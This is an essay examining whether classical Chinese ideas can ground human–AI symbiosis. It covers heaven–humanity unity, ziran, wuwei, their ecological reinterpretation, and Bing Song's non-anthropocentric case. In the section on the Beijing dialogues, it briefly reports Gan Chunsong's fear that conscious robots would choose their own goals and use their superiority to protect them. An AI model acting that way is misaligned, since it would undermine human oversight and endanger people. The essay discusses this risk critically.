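# Unity of Heaven and Humanity and Daoist Naturalness as Grounds for Human–AI Symbiosis

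## What heaven, naturalness and non-coercive action mean in the classical texts

Some Chinese philosophers and AI researchers hold that old ideas about the oneness of humans, nature and heaven prepare people to live alongside very capable AI. They mainly cite *tian ren he yi* (the unity of heaven and humanity) and two Daoist ideas, *ziran* (naturalness) and *wuwei* (non-coercive action). They often connect these with *gongsheng* (symbiosis), the modern Chinese word for living or growing together.

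These ideas come from Confucianism and Daoism, which both took shape in the centuries before the state of Qin unified China in 221 BCE. Confucians tried to put the world right through ritual, family duty and good government, while Daoists suspected that trying to put the world right had caused much of the trouble. The two basic Daoist books are the *Daodejing*, traditionally credited to a sage called Laozi, and the *Zhuangzi*. Under the Han dynasty (202 BCE to 220 CE), scholars developed accounts of how heaven and human affairs respond to each other. Under the Song (960 to 1279), Confucians made oneness with heaven a goal of moral training.

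### Heaven and humans

*Tian*, usually translated as "Heaven", is the hardest of the words to define. In *How heaven and humanity are united as one*, the philosopher Fan He (2022) separates three things that writers have meant by it when they speak of unity: a god or highest divine force, a natural order that has no god in it but embodies the highest moral principles, and nature in the modern sense of the environment. "One" also has several senses. Fan He borrows a list of them from the scholar P. J. Ivanhoe, which runs from strict identity (Clark Kent and Superman), through the parts of a living body and the members of an ecosystem, to the members of a club. Since humans and heaven are not identical, Fan He concludes that the phrase must have the weakest sense, in which the two are one in some respect and different in others. This conclusion is a little hasty, because the list has stronger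 senses in between, and some Song Confucians did speak of forming one body with all things. But it is still right to ask any author who invokes the unity in what respect heaven and humanity are one.

The *Luxuriant Dew of the Spring and Autumn Annals*, traditionally attributed to the Han Confucian scholar Dong Zhongshu (179–104 BCE), holds that heaven and humans are one in kind because both have the qi (the vital energy of which everything consists) of joy and anger. Joy belongs to spring and anger to autumn. The human body also corresponds to the year, with four limbs for the seasons, twelve large joints for the months and 366 small ones for the days. Things of one kind affect one another, as plucking one string makes another vibrate when the two are in tune. If a ruler governs badly, heaven therefore responds with flood, drought or a stranger omen, and a minister who can read the omen may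 tell the ruler to mend his ways. In practice, this idea of unity served to restrain emperors.

The same book has a second formula, in which heaven and humans come together as one with respect to names, because things agree with their names and names agree with heaven. Fan He takes the two formulas as evidence that even the compilers of a single Han text had not settled what the oneness consisted of.

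The most quoted Daoist line on the subject comes from chapter 2 of the *Zhuangzi*: heaven, earth and I were born together, and the ten thousand things (everything there is) are one with me. It follows a series of paradoxes about scale, in which nothing is bigger than the tip of an autumn hair and Mount Tai is small, and nobody lives longer than a dead child. These paradoxes suggest that size and length depend on one's standpoint, and that someone who takes no particular standpoint has no grounds for dividing up the world. The passage does not match human joints to anything in heaven or describe a heaven that judges governments. The speaker immediately questions his own conclusion by asking whether anyone can say that everything is one. The one and the saying of it make two, those two and the original one make three, and from there even a skilled calculator could not reach the end. Readers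 who quote the line alone as a doctrine about the cosmos omit Zhuangzi's doubt that it can be one.

Neither Dong nor Zhuangzi used the four characters *tian ren he yi*. According to Fan He, the Song Confucian Zhang Zai (1020–1077) was the first to use them as a term. Zhang wrote that Confucians reach sincerity through clear understanding and clear understanding through sincerity, and that heaven and humanity are therefore one. He added that learning can make a person a sage, and that a person who attains heaven does not leave the human behind. Heaven in this passage is the moral order of nature, and it does not have moods or send omens. People are joined to it by sincerity, a state that a student works towards over years of study.

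Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, about a century before Dong, opposed all of these views. In his "Discourse on Heaven" he argued that heaven keeps a constant course, which was the same under the sage-king Yao and the tyrant Jie. He held that people who store grain and spend carefully do not starve in a dry year, while those who neglect their fields go hungry even in a good one. When a community prays for rain and rain falls, he wrote, it would have rained anyway. For Xunzi, a wise person knows which work belongs to heaven and which to humans. Heaven has its seasons, earth has its resources, and humans have government. Humans form a triad with heaven and earth by doing their own part well, and he considered it muddled to neglect that part while longing for heaven's. He thought it better to use what heaven provides than to praise heaven for it.

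That leaves a kind of cooperation between parties that stay different and have different jobs. A classical model for two unlike agents in one world could start from Xunzi as easily as from Zhuangzi.

### Naturalness and non-coercive action

The early schools all used the term *dao*, "the Way". The character suggests a path and, by extension, the right course and the teaching that sets it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Laozi, the *Daodejing* is distinctive in using the word for the source of all things, which has no shape and no proper name. Commentators disagreed about what kind of source it was. In the Heshang Gong commentary, probably from the second century CE, the Way gives rise to a primal energy from which heaven, earth and people form. Wang Bi (226–249) took the Way to be a ground that any account of things has to presuppose, rather than any kind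 of stuff.

*Ziran* and *wuwei* describe how this Way works and how people who follow it should act. The three most important chapters for these terms, 25, 37 and 57, all appear in the Guodian bamboo slips, the oldest surviving copies of any part of the book. One scholar dates the copying of these slips to about 400 BCE. The two Daoist terms themselves are therefore ancient, unlike the four-character phrase about unity.

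*Ziran* literally means "self-so", or what a thing is or does of itself. Modern Chinese uses the same two characters for "nature", which misleads English readers and a fair number of Chinese ones. The book *Ziran* lists what the word brings to mind today, such as forests, streams and pandas with their bamboo, and sets these aside as the contemporary meaning. Ye (2026), in *Anti-interference and Eliminating the Scheming Mind*, traces the popularity of that meaning to modern translations of the Western word "Nature". The older sense was also broader. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the order of ziran includes gods, spirits, the king and the family.

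Chapter 25 of the *Daodejing* shows why "nature" is the wrong translation of *ziran*. It opens by describing something formless and complete that existed before heaven and earth, the mother of all things. The speaker does not know its name and calls it the Way for want of a better one. The speaker then says that humans model themselves on earth, earth on heaven, heaven on the Way, and the Way on *ziran*. If *ziran* meant the natural world, the Way would be modeling itself on something it had produced.

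Even with the right translation, the last step, in which the Way follows ziran, is odd. *Ziran and Continuous Orderly Transformation* (2025) retells a Tang dynasty debate in which a Daoist held that the Way is supreme and follows nothing. A Buddhist monk quoted the line about the Way following ziran back at him. The Daoist replied that ziran simply is the Way, and the monk asked whether ziran also follows the Way. When the Daoist said it does not, the monk concluded that the two cannot be the same thing, since the Way follows ziran but ziran does not follow the Way.

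Emperor Xuanzong of the Tang tried to avoid this problem by reading ziran as how the Way acts, rather than as something further for it to follow. The 2025 article instead attributes the ziran to the ten thousand things. On this reading, the Way follows how each thing goes of itself, and it is great because it produces things without dominating them. The article's best support is chapter 64, where the sage helps the ten thousand things to their ziran and does not dare to force them. Ye reads chapter 25 in much the same way. Other scholars still hold that the line is about the Way's own independence, and the wording is too terse to rule that out.

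*Wuwei* combines "not having" with "acting", and older translators wrote "inaction" or "taking no action". These translations fit poorly with the first line of chapter 37, in which the Way constantly practises wuwei, yet there is nothing it does not do. If lords and kings could keep to this, the ten thousand things would develop of themselves. If desires then stirred, the ruler would settle them with "nameless uncarved wood", an image of plainness, and the world would fall into order by itself. In chapter 57 a sage-ruler says that when he practises wuwei, the people transform themselves; when he loves stillness, they put themselves in order; when he does not meddle, they prosper; and when he wants little, they become simple of their own accord.

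Each of those lines involves two parties. When the ruler holds back, the people can act on their own, and Ye describes this as cause and effect, with one party's wuwei bringing about another party's ziran. *From Noncoercive Action to Shapelessness* adopts Roger Ames's definition of wuwei as the absence of any course of action that interferes with the things "contained within one's field of influence". Advice to act this way only makes sense for an agent that has a field of influence, and in the *Daodejing* that agent is usually the Way or a king.

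The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts wuwei with action that springs from self-serving desire. There is no list of forbidden acts. The *Daodejing* condemns heavy taxes, cruel punishments and wars of aggression, but it does not rule out all fighting.

A rival translation of wuwei, "effortless action", is common in reference works such as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Daoist Philosophy*. *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism* (Zhu, Mah and Cho, 2026) also uses it in drawing on Daoist ideas for the design of interactive systems. "Effortless" describes how an action feels or looks from the doer's side, while "non-coercive" describes what it does to somebody else. A practised burglar might steal effortlessly, but on the Stanford reading theft cannot be wuwei, because a person with the wuwei attitude would never have the desire behind it.

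Ziran (naturalness) also has more than one sense. Ye distinguishes freedom from outside force, which is Laozi's concern, from freedom from inner calculation, which enters with Zhuangzi and is what people mean when they call a smile natural. A premise about one sense does not by itself support a conclusion about the other.

The philosopher Lao Sze-kwang raised a harder problem with using naturalness as a guide, which *Ziran and Continuous Orderly Transformation* tries to answer. Anyone who praises the natural must distinguish it from the unnatural, but deceit, for example, grows out of abilities that people have by nature. The same difficulty seems to arise in Chapter 37, where things develop of themselves and desires then stir without anyone forcing them. Xunzi concluded that people left to their ziran will end in disorder.

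The article replies that Laozi's ziran includes order. The Way sustains an unbroken process of change, so a thing is in its ziran as long as it changes along with that process, and departs from it by staying fixed in a single state. A violent wind, for example, does not last the morning. Rulers who permanently exalt the talented or prize rare goods cause disorder because they are trying to fix one state in place. This is a coherent reading of the *Daodejing* but an only partly satisfying answer to Lao, because plenty of ugly things also change continuously. The reply then depends on the meaning of "orderly", which somebody still has to interpret, and in the *Daodejing* that is the sage's job.

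### One doctrine or several

In *Daoist Philosophy* (2007), Lu Guolong combined these ideas into a single Chinese view of the world, treating the unity of heaven and humanity as the natural and intrinsic condition of Chinese thought. In his account, Confucians and Daoists share this ideal, but Confucians move from the human toward heaven through family relations and moral teaching, while Daoists move from heaven toward the human, taking the natural course of things as their measure. Lu then offered this unity to the world as a cure for a Western conflict between technology and the humanistic spirit. Arguments that present the same unity as a preparation for AI closely resemble Lu's.

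In *Daoist Unique Pursuit of Tianren Heyi*, Huang and Zhao (2026) argue that the unity of heaven and humanity has a history, with a beginning and several turns, and that some of the oldest sources prefer separation. Their main evidence is a story in the *Guoyu*, an early collection of speeches. In it, a minister explains that people and spirits did not mingle in ancient times. Later they did, with disastrous results, until the ruler Zhuanxu restored good order by putting one officer in charge of heaven and another in charge of earth, which cut the communication between the two. Many present-day Confucian scholars read the episode as the tragic end of an original harmony, but Huang and Zhao, following the historian Michael Puett, find that the wording does not support this reading.

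They then narrate Chinese history as a series of "transgressions" across the boundary. Late in the Shang dynasty, the high god's title began to include dead royal ancestors. Zhou poets sang that heaven gave birth to the people, which made heaven and the people one substance. Zhou kings claimed heaven's mandate for themselves alone, and the First Emperor of Qin took a divine title while still alive. In this account, what Lu calls an original condition appears as the result of repeated power grabs.

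The *Guoyu* story is evidence of what its tellers believed about a remote past, not of what happened in it. Calling the later steps transgressions also assumes that the boundary should have stayed where it was. But Huang and Zhao do not need to show that separation was the original Chinese view. Respected early texts praised separation, which is enough to refute the claim that everyone always assumed unity.

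Huang and Zhao also revise the distinction between the Confucian and Daoist routes. They argue that both work upward, Confucians from the moral law that people find in themselves and Daoists from the order that they find in nature. The Daoist route is distinguished by its focus on the body. Practitioners sought oneness, along with long life or immortality, by compounding elixirs ("external alchemy") and by meditation and the circulation of breath and energy ("internal alchemy"). A Confucian official instead served his family and state, though he too would have said that he was drawing near to heaven.

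Huang and Zhao conclude that both routes are anthropocentric, because in each humans rise towards heaven by their own effort, and they put the two in the same class as Western humanism. This should worry anyone who cites the unity in support of non-anthropocentrism, the view that humans are not the centre or summit of the world. They apply a Lutheran standard, under which only revelation that comes down from God counts as a real alternative. A Daoist has no reason to accept that standard, and Huang and Zhao concede that Daoist stillness and wuwei fit poorly with a picture of rational striving. But part of their objection holds without the theology, because most accounts of the unity describe what a human being can attain.

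Huang and Zhao question the history of the idea, while Fan He questions whether the phrase has any fixed content. The phrase does not appear in the pre-Qin texts, which date from the period when the major schools formed, or in the Han texts. Huang and Zhao attribute it to Confucians of the later Han, but they cite no passage. Fan He quotes Han phrases that come close to it and the sentence by Zhang Zai in which it appears, so the Song date seems safer. The scholar Liu Xiaogan found the phrase in at least 330 places between the thirteenth century and the early twentieth, with shifting senses, but found no philosopher of those centuries who built a system on it.

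The phrase "unity of heaven and humanity" became famous in the twentieth century, after the May Fourth Movement of 1919 had criticized Chinese tradition as an obstacle to modernity and some scholars wanted to explain what that tradition could offer the world. Three of its leading promoters understood it differently. Jin Yuelin meant the merging of subject and object, Qian Mu meant the harmony of human life with heaven's mandate, and Ji Xianlin meant the harmony of humans with nature. The modern environmental revival of the phrase draws on Ji's interpretation.

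The historian Yu Yingshi defended the phrase as the name of a way of thinking that runs through Chinese art, religion and politics, whether or not a given text contains the words. Liu replied that every ancient Chinese thinker discussed heaven and earth somehow, so almost any thought would qualify on Yu's terms. Liu's argument is stronger. The missing words matter less, since an idea can exist before its label, as Fan He grants. The more serious problem is breadth, because a premise that fits Dong's omens, Zhuangzi's paradoxes and Zhang Zai's self-cultivation equally well is not much help with a case that none of them considered.

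Fan He would therefore start again from *tong*, a word that usually appears in English as "sameness" and that several early schools really did use. On the definition in the paper, different things are tong when they share at least one feature and become one with respect to it, so whoever claims oneness has to name the feature. Fan He then describes three ideals:

- The Mohists, followers of the thinker Mozi, had *shangtong*, "conforming upward". Common people conform absolutely to their district heads, and so on up through the ranks to the Son of Heaven, while everyone takes as a standard what heaven wants, which is that people care for and benefit one another.
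- The Confucian *datong*, or "great unity", is a society in which people have practised ritual until good conduct comes without strain.
- Daoists had *xuantong*, "mysterious sameness", which the *Wenzi* develops most fully. Someone who regulates the breath and lets go of desires, and of judgements of right and wrong, ceases to find a boundary between self and world.

This is a better way to read the texts, but it is less convincing as a replacement doctrine, because three schools that use one word for obedience, ritual and meditative calm do not agree with one another either. The passage on the great unity also describes a well-ordered society but does not mention oneness with heaven. Fan He makes that connection using other lines in the same chapter, about ritual and heaven's way. This resembles what Yu did with the older phrase and has a similar weakness.

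### Fact and achievement

"Unity" can mean that heaven and humans are already one, whatever anyone does, or that they can become one if someone works to bring that about. These two claims differ considerably in strength.

Dong's correspondences describe a unity that already exists. In his account, a tyrant has as many joints as a sage, and his misrule brings on floods because he too is linked to heaven. Zhuangzi's line also reads as a statement of how things are, although few people see it. Zhang Zai's unity, by contrast, comes at the end of a course of study, and each of Fan He's three ideals is a state that people reach by effort, through obedience, ritual or training of breath and mind. The character *he*, "unite", also suggests something to be achieved. It originally pictured a lid on a bronze vessel, two separate parts that make a whole when someone puts them together. Cheng Hao and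 Cheng Yi, Song Confucians of Zhang's own time, objected to talk of "uniting" heaven and humanity because the word implied a gap between the two, and they held that there was none.

Arguments about AI tend to slide from one claim to the other. If the unity of all things is a fact, it is easy to show that AI is part of it, because engineers make the machines from metals found in the ground and train them on what people have written. But smallpox and tyrants are part of it too, so belonging to the whole does not show that humans and AI will live in harmony. Harmony falls under the second claim, to which the classical authors attached conditions. Somebody would have to show either that an AI can meet those conditions, such as sincerity in Zhang Zai's sense, or that it is enough for humans to meet them.

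A defender can reply that seeing the fact helps bring about the achievement, because people who regard AI as part of their own world will fear it less and build it more carefully. That may well be true, but it is a claim about human psychology that needs its own evidence, and it does not show how the AI will behave.

### The removal test

The removal test is a simple way to find out how much the classical material contributes to each proposal about AI. We remove the classical premise and check whether the conclusion still follows from what remains.

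An argument for human–AI symbiosis can mention the unity of heaven and humanity without depending on it. An essayist might write that heaven and humanity are one, that an AI running a city's reservoirs needs the city's electricity as much as the city needs its water, and that each therefore has a reason to keep the other going. The conclusion follows from the mutual dependence alone, so a reader who has never heard of Zhang Zai can accept it, or can challenge it by asking what happens once the AI has its own power station. If the essayist instead argues that the AI will spare the city because the parts of one whole do not harm each other, the argument depends entirely on the unity, and the essayist has to say which unity is meant and why anyone should believe that it restrains an AI.

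## An earlier borrowing: unity with heaven as environmental ethics

Before anyone applied the unity of heaven and humanity to AI, several Chinese scholars offered it as an answer to the ecological crisis. Much like the later proponents of applying it to AI, they argued that modern technology has set people against something they depend on, and that an old Chinese idea can repair the relationship. Critics have since compared the environmental version with the classical texts and with what happened to China's forests. Readers can make similar comparisons for most of the AI proposals.

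### Three proposals

In his last essay, which a Taiwanese newspaper published in September 1990, the historian Qian Mu (1895–1990) proposed the unity of heaven and humanity as Chinese culture's possible contribution to the future of humankind. The Harvard philosopher Tu Weiming reports in *The Ecological Turn in New Confucian Humanism* (2001) that Qian's wife and students doubted that this was new, since the idea was centuries old. According to Tu, Qian insisted that he had had a personal enlightenment and that his understanding was wholly original. Tu's account doesn't make clear what was original about it. He describes it as a mutuality between the human heart-mind and the Way of Heaven, which could be a theory of moral psychology that doesn't concern the natural environment.

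Ji Xianlin, a scholar of languages at Peking University, made the environmental meaning explicit. In a lecture printed in Hou, Ji and Zhang's *Lectures on National Learning* (1996), he said that people can either seize food and clothing from nature or accept them as they would a present from a friend. He said the West had chosen conquest, and that nature punishes those who take it too far. Friendship requires mutual understanding, and he took "unity of heaven and humanity" to mean this. He also rejected the hope that better technology would repair the damage, because he expected it to make things worse.

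Ji admitted that only events in the twenty-first century could prove him right. He compared forecasters to two short-sighted men who agree to test their eyes by reading a plaque at a temple. One finds out the wording beforehand and recites it confidently, then learns that nobody has hung the plaque yet.

Tu gave the movement its name. Qian in Taiwan, Tang Junyi in Hong Kong and Feng Youlan in Beijing were "New Confucians", modern philosophers who wanted to renew the tradition. Tu argued that in old age all three had independently reached the unity of heaven and humanity as their final position. Feng's case is the most striking, because he had earlier embraced the Marxist idea of struggle. Tu called the shared position "anthropocosmic", meaning that humans are embedded in the cosmic order, and contrasted it with an anthropocentric view in which humans are alienated from nature. But he also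 asked whether the three men were conscious of the ecological implications, and he does not fully answer. The "ecological turn" seems to be largely Tu's own contribution.

### How heaven became nature

Each of these proposals depends on reading *tian* as something like the natural environment, which is only one of its several senses. Ji simplified the word, acknowledging its many meanings but holding that they all reduce to "nature", and he took "humanity" to mean ordinary mortals like himself. Zhang Dainian, a philosopher who spoke in the same lecture series, reached this reading by choosing among earlier claims. He dismissed Dong Zhongshu's matching of bones to months as far-fetched, and he also dismissed the Song Confucian claim that heaven's way consists of the four Confucian virtues. He kept the claim that humans are part of nature, which he compared with remarks by Friedrich Engels.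 Later writers could then simply define *tian* this way. Cipriani, writing on Chinese ideas of environmental beauty, glosses *tian* in this phrase as "nature" and, by extension, the environment.

The ecological reading combines Xunzi's idea of heaven with Zhang Zai's idea of unity, though neither thinker held both. Of the early thinkers, Xunzi had the idea of heaven closest to the modern sense of nature, but he wanted people to keep heaven's work and human work apart.

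Chinese critics noticed the problem early. In *On the "Heaven" of "Unity of Heaven and Humanity"*, Wang and Wan (1999) replied to two authors who had defined heaven as the natural world of sun and moon, wind and thunder, mountains and water. Wang and Wan pointed out that Shang nobles threatened their slaves in heaven's name, that the Duke of Zhou justified conquering the Shang by saying heaven had withdrawn its support, and that Confucius credited heaven with his own virtue. They concluded that the phrase has an ancient ethical meaning, not a modern ecological one. Ren (2026), in *From Religious to Philosophical "Unity of Heaven and Humanity"*, likewise finds that heaven in the earliest sources is a ruling deity, not nature.

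Tang Daixing's *On the Starting Point of Unity of Heaven and Man* (2017) gives the most detailed criticism. Tang puts the modern literature at nearly 2,600 articles and attributes its growth to the environmental crisis and the wish to solve it. He then turns to Zhang Zai, who was trying to rebuild Confucian learning in competition with Buddhism and Daoism. On Tang's reading, the "human" in Zhang's phrase is the sage or the ruler who hopes to become one, and "heaven" is heavenly virtue. Zhang even warned against confusing humans with heaven, since heaven moves all things without the worries that a sage has because he is humane.

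Tang is persuasive about the sentence containing the phrase, but he pushes the point too far. In the same chapter, Zhang calls all people his brothers and sisters and all things his companions, and a reader can fairly find some concern for the non-human world in that line.

Tu also quotes a text that suits the ecological side even better, by the Ming Confucian Wang Yangming (1472–1529). Wang argues that anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm, which shows that our humanity forms "one body" with the child. Someone may object that the child is of our own kind, so Wang moves on to the cries of animals facing slaughter, then to broken plants, and finally to shattered tiles and stones, over which we still feel regret. At each step he removes something we share with the object, and the feeling remains. But Wang gives humans priority within this one body. In the *Instructions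 for Practical Living*, a record of his conversations, he accepts that we feed plants to animals and butcher animals to feed our parents and guests.

### China and the West

Ji also contrasted a "synthetic" East that befriends nature with an "analytic" West that attacks it. The literary scholar Zhang Longxi (2010), in *Heaven and Man from a cross-cultural perspective*, checks this contrast against the writings of Dong Zhongshu. Dong wrote that "Man is above and beyond all ten thousand things", and offered as evidence that other creatures stoop as they move while only humans stand upright. Zhang Longxi compares this with Milton's description of Adam and Eve as "Godlike erect". He also finds that people in medieval and Renaissance Europe matched the human body to the cosmos, so neither this correspondence nor the high rank of humans belongs to one civilization.

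The contrast between China and the West usually comes with the claim that Western modernity brought ecological disaster to China, and that the way out is to rediscover the ecological wisdom of the past. Heiner Roetz addresses this claim in *Chinese 'Unity of Man and Nature'* (2013). He does not excuse the West, and he grants that China has had the idea of a sympathetic relationship with nature, above all in Daoist philosophy. But he denies that there is a cultural dichotomy between China and the West.

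The classical texts give him good support. The *Mencius*, a central Confucian book, praises the Duke of Zhou for driving tigers, leopards, rhinoceroses and elephants far away, after which the whole world rejoiced. The *Zhuangzi* does protest against the mastery of nature, in a chapter about a famous horse-trainer who brands, clips and bridles his animals until more than half are dead. The protest only makes sense in a society where people admired such trainers. Both attitudes existed in early China, as they did in Europe.

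### What happened to the forests

The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan (1968), in *Discrepancies between Environmental Attitude and Behaviour*, compared ideals with conduct in Europe and China and found a wide gap in both. In China, Mencius advised rulers to allow axes into the woods only in the proper season, and the *Rites of Zhou* describes officials in charge of mountains and forests. Yet people burned forests to deprive dangerous animals of cover, felled timber for large cities and made charcoal to smelt iron. The bureaucracy also used up trees by writing with ink made from pine soot. Buddhists protected the trees around their temples, but Buddhism also brought cremation to China, which was common enough between the tenth and fourteenth centuries to cause a timber shortage along the southeastern coast.

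Mark Elvin (2004), in *The Retreat of the Elephants*, tells the story over a much longer period. About four thousand years ago, elephants lived as far north as the Beijing area. Today a few survive in protected areas near the border with Burma. Farmers cleared the elephants' forests and killed the animals to protect crops, and hunters killed them for ivory. Elvin treats the elephants' retreat as a measure of how far Chinese farming had advanced. He explains that advance largely by power and profit, since cleared land yielded grain, taxes and soldiers, and a state that kept its forests risked losing to a neighbour that had cleared its own.

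This evidence shows that the ideals did not prevent enormous damage, but not that they had no effect, because there is no comparable China without them. The temple groves suggest that an ideal could protect trees where somebody owned and guarded the land.

Defenders reply that an ideal can be sound even if nobody lives up to it. Ji himself conceded that China had the thought without the conduct. His examples were recent: the filling-in of part of Lake Dian in Yunnan to make fields, the logging of Xishuangbanna, and the 1958 slogan that the land would yield as much as people dared to ask of it. The defenders' reply is logically correct, since honesty would still be a virtue even if everyone lied.

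But Ji and Tu were also offering a remedy. Tu blamed China's narrow pursuit of wealth and power on its turn away from its own tradition. Most of the damage that Tuan and Elvin describe happened while educated Chinese were still studying that tradition, so going back to it would not be enough. Anyone proposing a return would have to say what would be different this time, such as a law, a price on timber or an official with the power to stop the logging. Anyone who expects engineers raised on the unity of heaven and humanity to build safer machines has to answer the same question.

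### Chen Xia's argument from disease

Chen Xia, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes an ecological argument from a different source in her chapter of Song and Zhan's *Gongsheng Across Contexts* (2024), a collection on symbiosis. She relies on the *Taiping Jing* ("Scripture of Great Peace"), a Daoist religious text from the Han dynasty. The text originated in a time of war, epidemics, floods and droughts, and was meant to explain why these disasters kept recurring.

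The explanation is *chengfu*, "inheriting and transmitting". People's misdeeds pile up, and their descendants suffer for things they did not do. Each person inherits from the previous five generations and passes something on to the next five, so one cycle covers ten generations. This describes environmental debt well, because the people who burn the fuel and those who live with the result may be a century apart.

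Chen's title comes from a passage about illness. In it, tian is free of disease if people are, half of it is affected if half of them are ill, and all of it is affected if everyone is ill, young and old. Tian lets people fall ill in the hope that they will wake up. Illness here is a symptom from which an observer can infer that something is wrong with the larger order. Chen also wants it to support a duty, so she turns to other passages, in which all things depend on humans for their safety and humans are their "king", who fails at his job if he neglects his subjects.

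She adds the *Taiping Jing*'s definition of wealth, by which the world is rich when all twelve thousand kinds of plants and beings are alive and becomes poorer as kinds are lost. The loss of even one kind damages the whole system of tian. Chen also takes up the scripture's demand that the rich relieve the poor, since people without enough to eat have little choice but to overuse the land.

If we apply the removal test and take out tian, polluted air still makes people ill, the loss of species still harms those who depend on them, and later generations still inherit the damage. Ordinary ecology and a concern for fairness are therefore enough to support Chen's practical conclusions. The scripture adds a memorable way of counting wealth and a strong sense of responsibility, which may matter a lot to readers who care about the tradition. But it leaves humans at the top, and her argument depends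 on this, because only a creature with that much power over the others could have the duty she describes.

### The environmental cost of AI

The journal article *The Harmony between "Unity of Heaven and Man" and "Instrumental Rationality"* applies the ecological reading directly to AI, starting from the environmental risks of generative AI. Developers already speak of "Green AI", and governments have written green principles into their policies. The article argues that technical and policy measures are not enough and that green values must become part of the culture in which people develop AI.

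The article criticises instrumental rationality, the habit of looking for efficient means to an end without asking whether the end is worth pursuing. It argues that this habit dominates AI governance worldwide, and treats the difficulties of regulating AI after the fact as a sign of the habit's limits. It draws on the unity of heaven and humanity for a view of the world as an organic whole, a dialectical way of thinking and an ecological ethic. It proposes reconciling these with instrumental rationality in an "ecological rationality" that would shape ideas, institutions and behaviour.

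The case against after-the-fact regulation is weaker than it looks, because a government could require a company to account for a data centre's water and electricity use before building it, and this would still be an instrumental measure. The removal test also gives a familiar result, since anyone who cares about the climate or the water supply already has a reason to want AI that uses less electricity and water. The unity of heaven and humanity may still help us judge whether a given use of AI is worth the harm it does to everything else, which efficiency alone does not settle.

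Even so, the idea is better suited to this use than to relations with an intelligent agent. Here AI is something humans do to the natural world, like smelting iron or making ink, so the two parties are still humans and nature, as in the ecological reading. Only humans have to change their conduct. People can take less water from a river without needing it to understand or accept Zhang Zai's ideas, and the river has no plans of its own that their restraint would help it pursue.

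A very capable AI might do that. Living well with it would depend on the AI's behaviour as well as on humans', and neither Ji's friendship with nature nor Chen's duty of care gives a reason to expect the AI to behave well. The ecological argument could ignore this question because rivers and forests have no intentions.

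## Bing Song and the Beijing dialogues: a cosmology without humans at the top

A series of meetings in Beijing helped bring these ideas into the discussion of AI. The Berggruen Institute, which organizes exchanges between Eastern and Western thinkers, has a China Center there. For eighteen months from late 2017, the center held dialogues and workshops for AI scientists and philosophers. Most of the philosophers had a background in Confucianism, Daoism or Buddhism.

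The center put four questions to the participants:

- How is the essence of humans, nature and machines changing in an age of new technology?
- What ethical framework, if any, should govern relations between humans and machines?
- Which human values, if any, should AI contain or learn?
- How might the new technologies affect the future of Chinese philosophy?

Two books followed, both edited by Bing Song, who directs the China Center and also co-edited the collection containing Chen Xia's chapter on disease. Citic Press published the first, the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, in Chinese in early 2020, with essays by seventeen contributors. The second, an English volume of nine essays, most of them translated from the Chinese book, came out in 2021.

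The contributors disagreed sharply. Gan Chunsong, a Confucian, feared that conscious robots would choose their own goals and use their physical and mental superiority to protect those goals. Liu Fenghe, writing from a Buddhist standpoint, denied that a machine could ever have its own consciousness. Zhang Xianglong saw "the seeds of consciousness" in deep learning and wanted families and Confucian communities to tame it. Gai Fei welcomed superintelligence as a possible new kind of Daoist immortal, while Zhao Tingyang wanted to stop work on any AI that could reflect on itself.

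### Song's argument

In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song says that there has been "much less panic" in China than in the West about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity. The essay appeared in *Noema*, the institute's magazine. Her main explanation is non-anthropocentrism, and her argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Heaven, earth and humans form a triad. Humans are one part of this larger order, and they flourish only if they follow its laws.
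2. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not put humans in a supreme position, and do not treat humans and nature as competitors.
3. People have always lived with beings that are more capable than they are in some ways. Daoist teaching has many immortals, and an AI could be another kind of super-being.
4. An AI more capable than humans is therefore less alarming than it seems to people who think that humans belong at the top.

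Song takes the triad of heaven, earth and humanity from the *Yijing*, or *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination manual that both Confucians and Daoists revered. She reads the unity of heaven and humanity ecologically, as a unity of humans and nature, and she cites Zhuangzi's line about being one with all things but omits the doubt that follows it. The triad may still place humans too high for her purpose, because it gives them one of three places in a world of countless other things. By Song's own account, they also have a unique ability to learn from nature and help heaven and earth flourish.

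The second premise suits Buddhism best, because Buddhists hold that all sentient beings are equal and have Buddha-nature. It suits Confucianism least, because Xunzi ranked humans above other beings. He wrote that water and fire have qi, plants also have life, animals also have awareness, and only humans have a sense of what is right as well, which makes them the most precious things under heaven. He added that humans are weaker than oxen and slower than horses but use both because humans can form communities. Heaven still ranks above humans in Xunzi, as Song could reply, but that doesn't settle where humans rank in relation to a machine.

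The third premise depends on the words "in some ways". Hawks see better than people do, and nobody finds that disturbing. A superintelligence would be better than humans at nearly every mental task, including outmanoeuvring people. Immortals are a closer comparison, and stories about them may make the idea of such a being less shocking, but they are not evidence that a real one would be safe. In Dong Zhongshu's account, heaven is more capable than humans and harms them by sending floods.

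Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion only partly follows. People may fear losing their special status to superintelligence, or they may fear losing control of their future, or losing their lives. Song's premises answer the first fear well, since people who never thought humans were at the top have no such rank to lose. They do much less to answer the second, because people who never thought this can still have good reason to fear something powerful enough to control or kill them.

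In her introduction to the English book, Song seems to have the first fear mainly in mind. She says that people who see humanity as one form of existence among others put less weight on independent personhood and agency. Her conclusion there is also more cautious. She writes that living with more capable beings "will not inevitably lead to an unimaginable dystopia". Most people who worry about AI would agree, since they are trying to prevent an outcome they consider possible but not inevitable.

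### Should AI be welcomed or held back?

Song also draws a different conclusion from the unity of humans and nature. AI is not a "natural" development, she writes, so respect for natural ways of life should guide it and sometimes suppress it. She reports that many philosophers in China have been arguing for this. Robin Wang, for example, thinks AI would go against the Way if it alienated humans from the natural world.

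Song's two conclusions don't contradict each other, since people can be calm about fire and still have strict rules about where it may be lit. The problem is that she describes AI differently to reach each one. She treats it as one more member of an order that already contains many kinds of beings when arguing that it is less alarming, but as a human-made intrusion on that order when justifying its suppression. The unity of humans and nature doesn't settle which description is right, so each conclusion depends on a further premise about AI.

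Song is aware of the tension. In her introduction, she presents the suppressing view as the conventional one and then says that the matter looks different from another perspective, but she doesn't say how to choose between them. The choice would matter if a company proposed to train a system much more capable than any human. A regulator who followed one reading would make room for a new companion, while one who followed the other might refuse permission.

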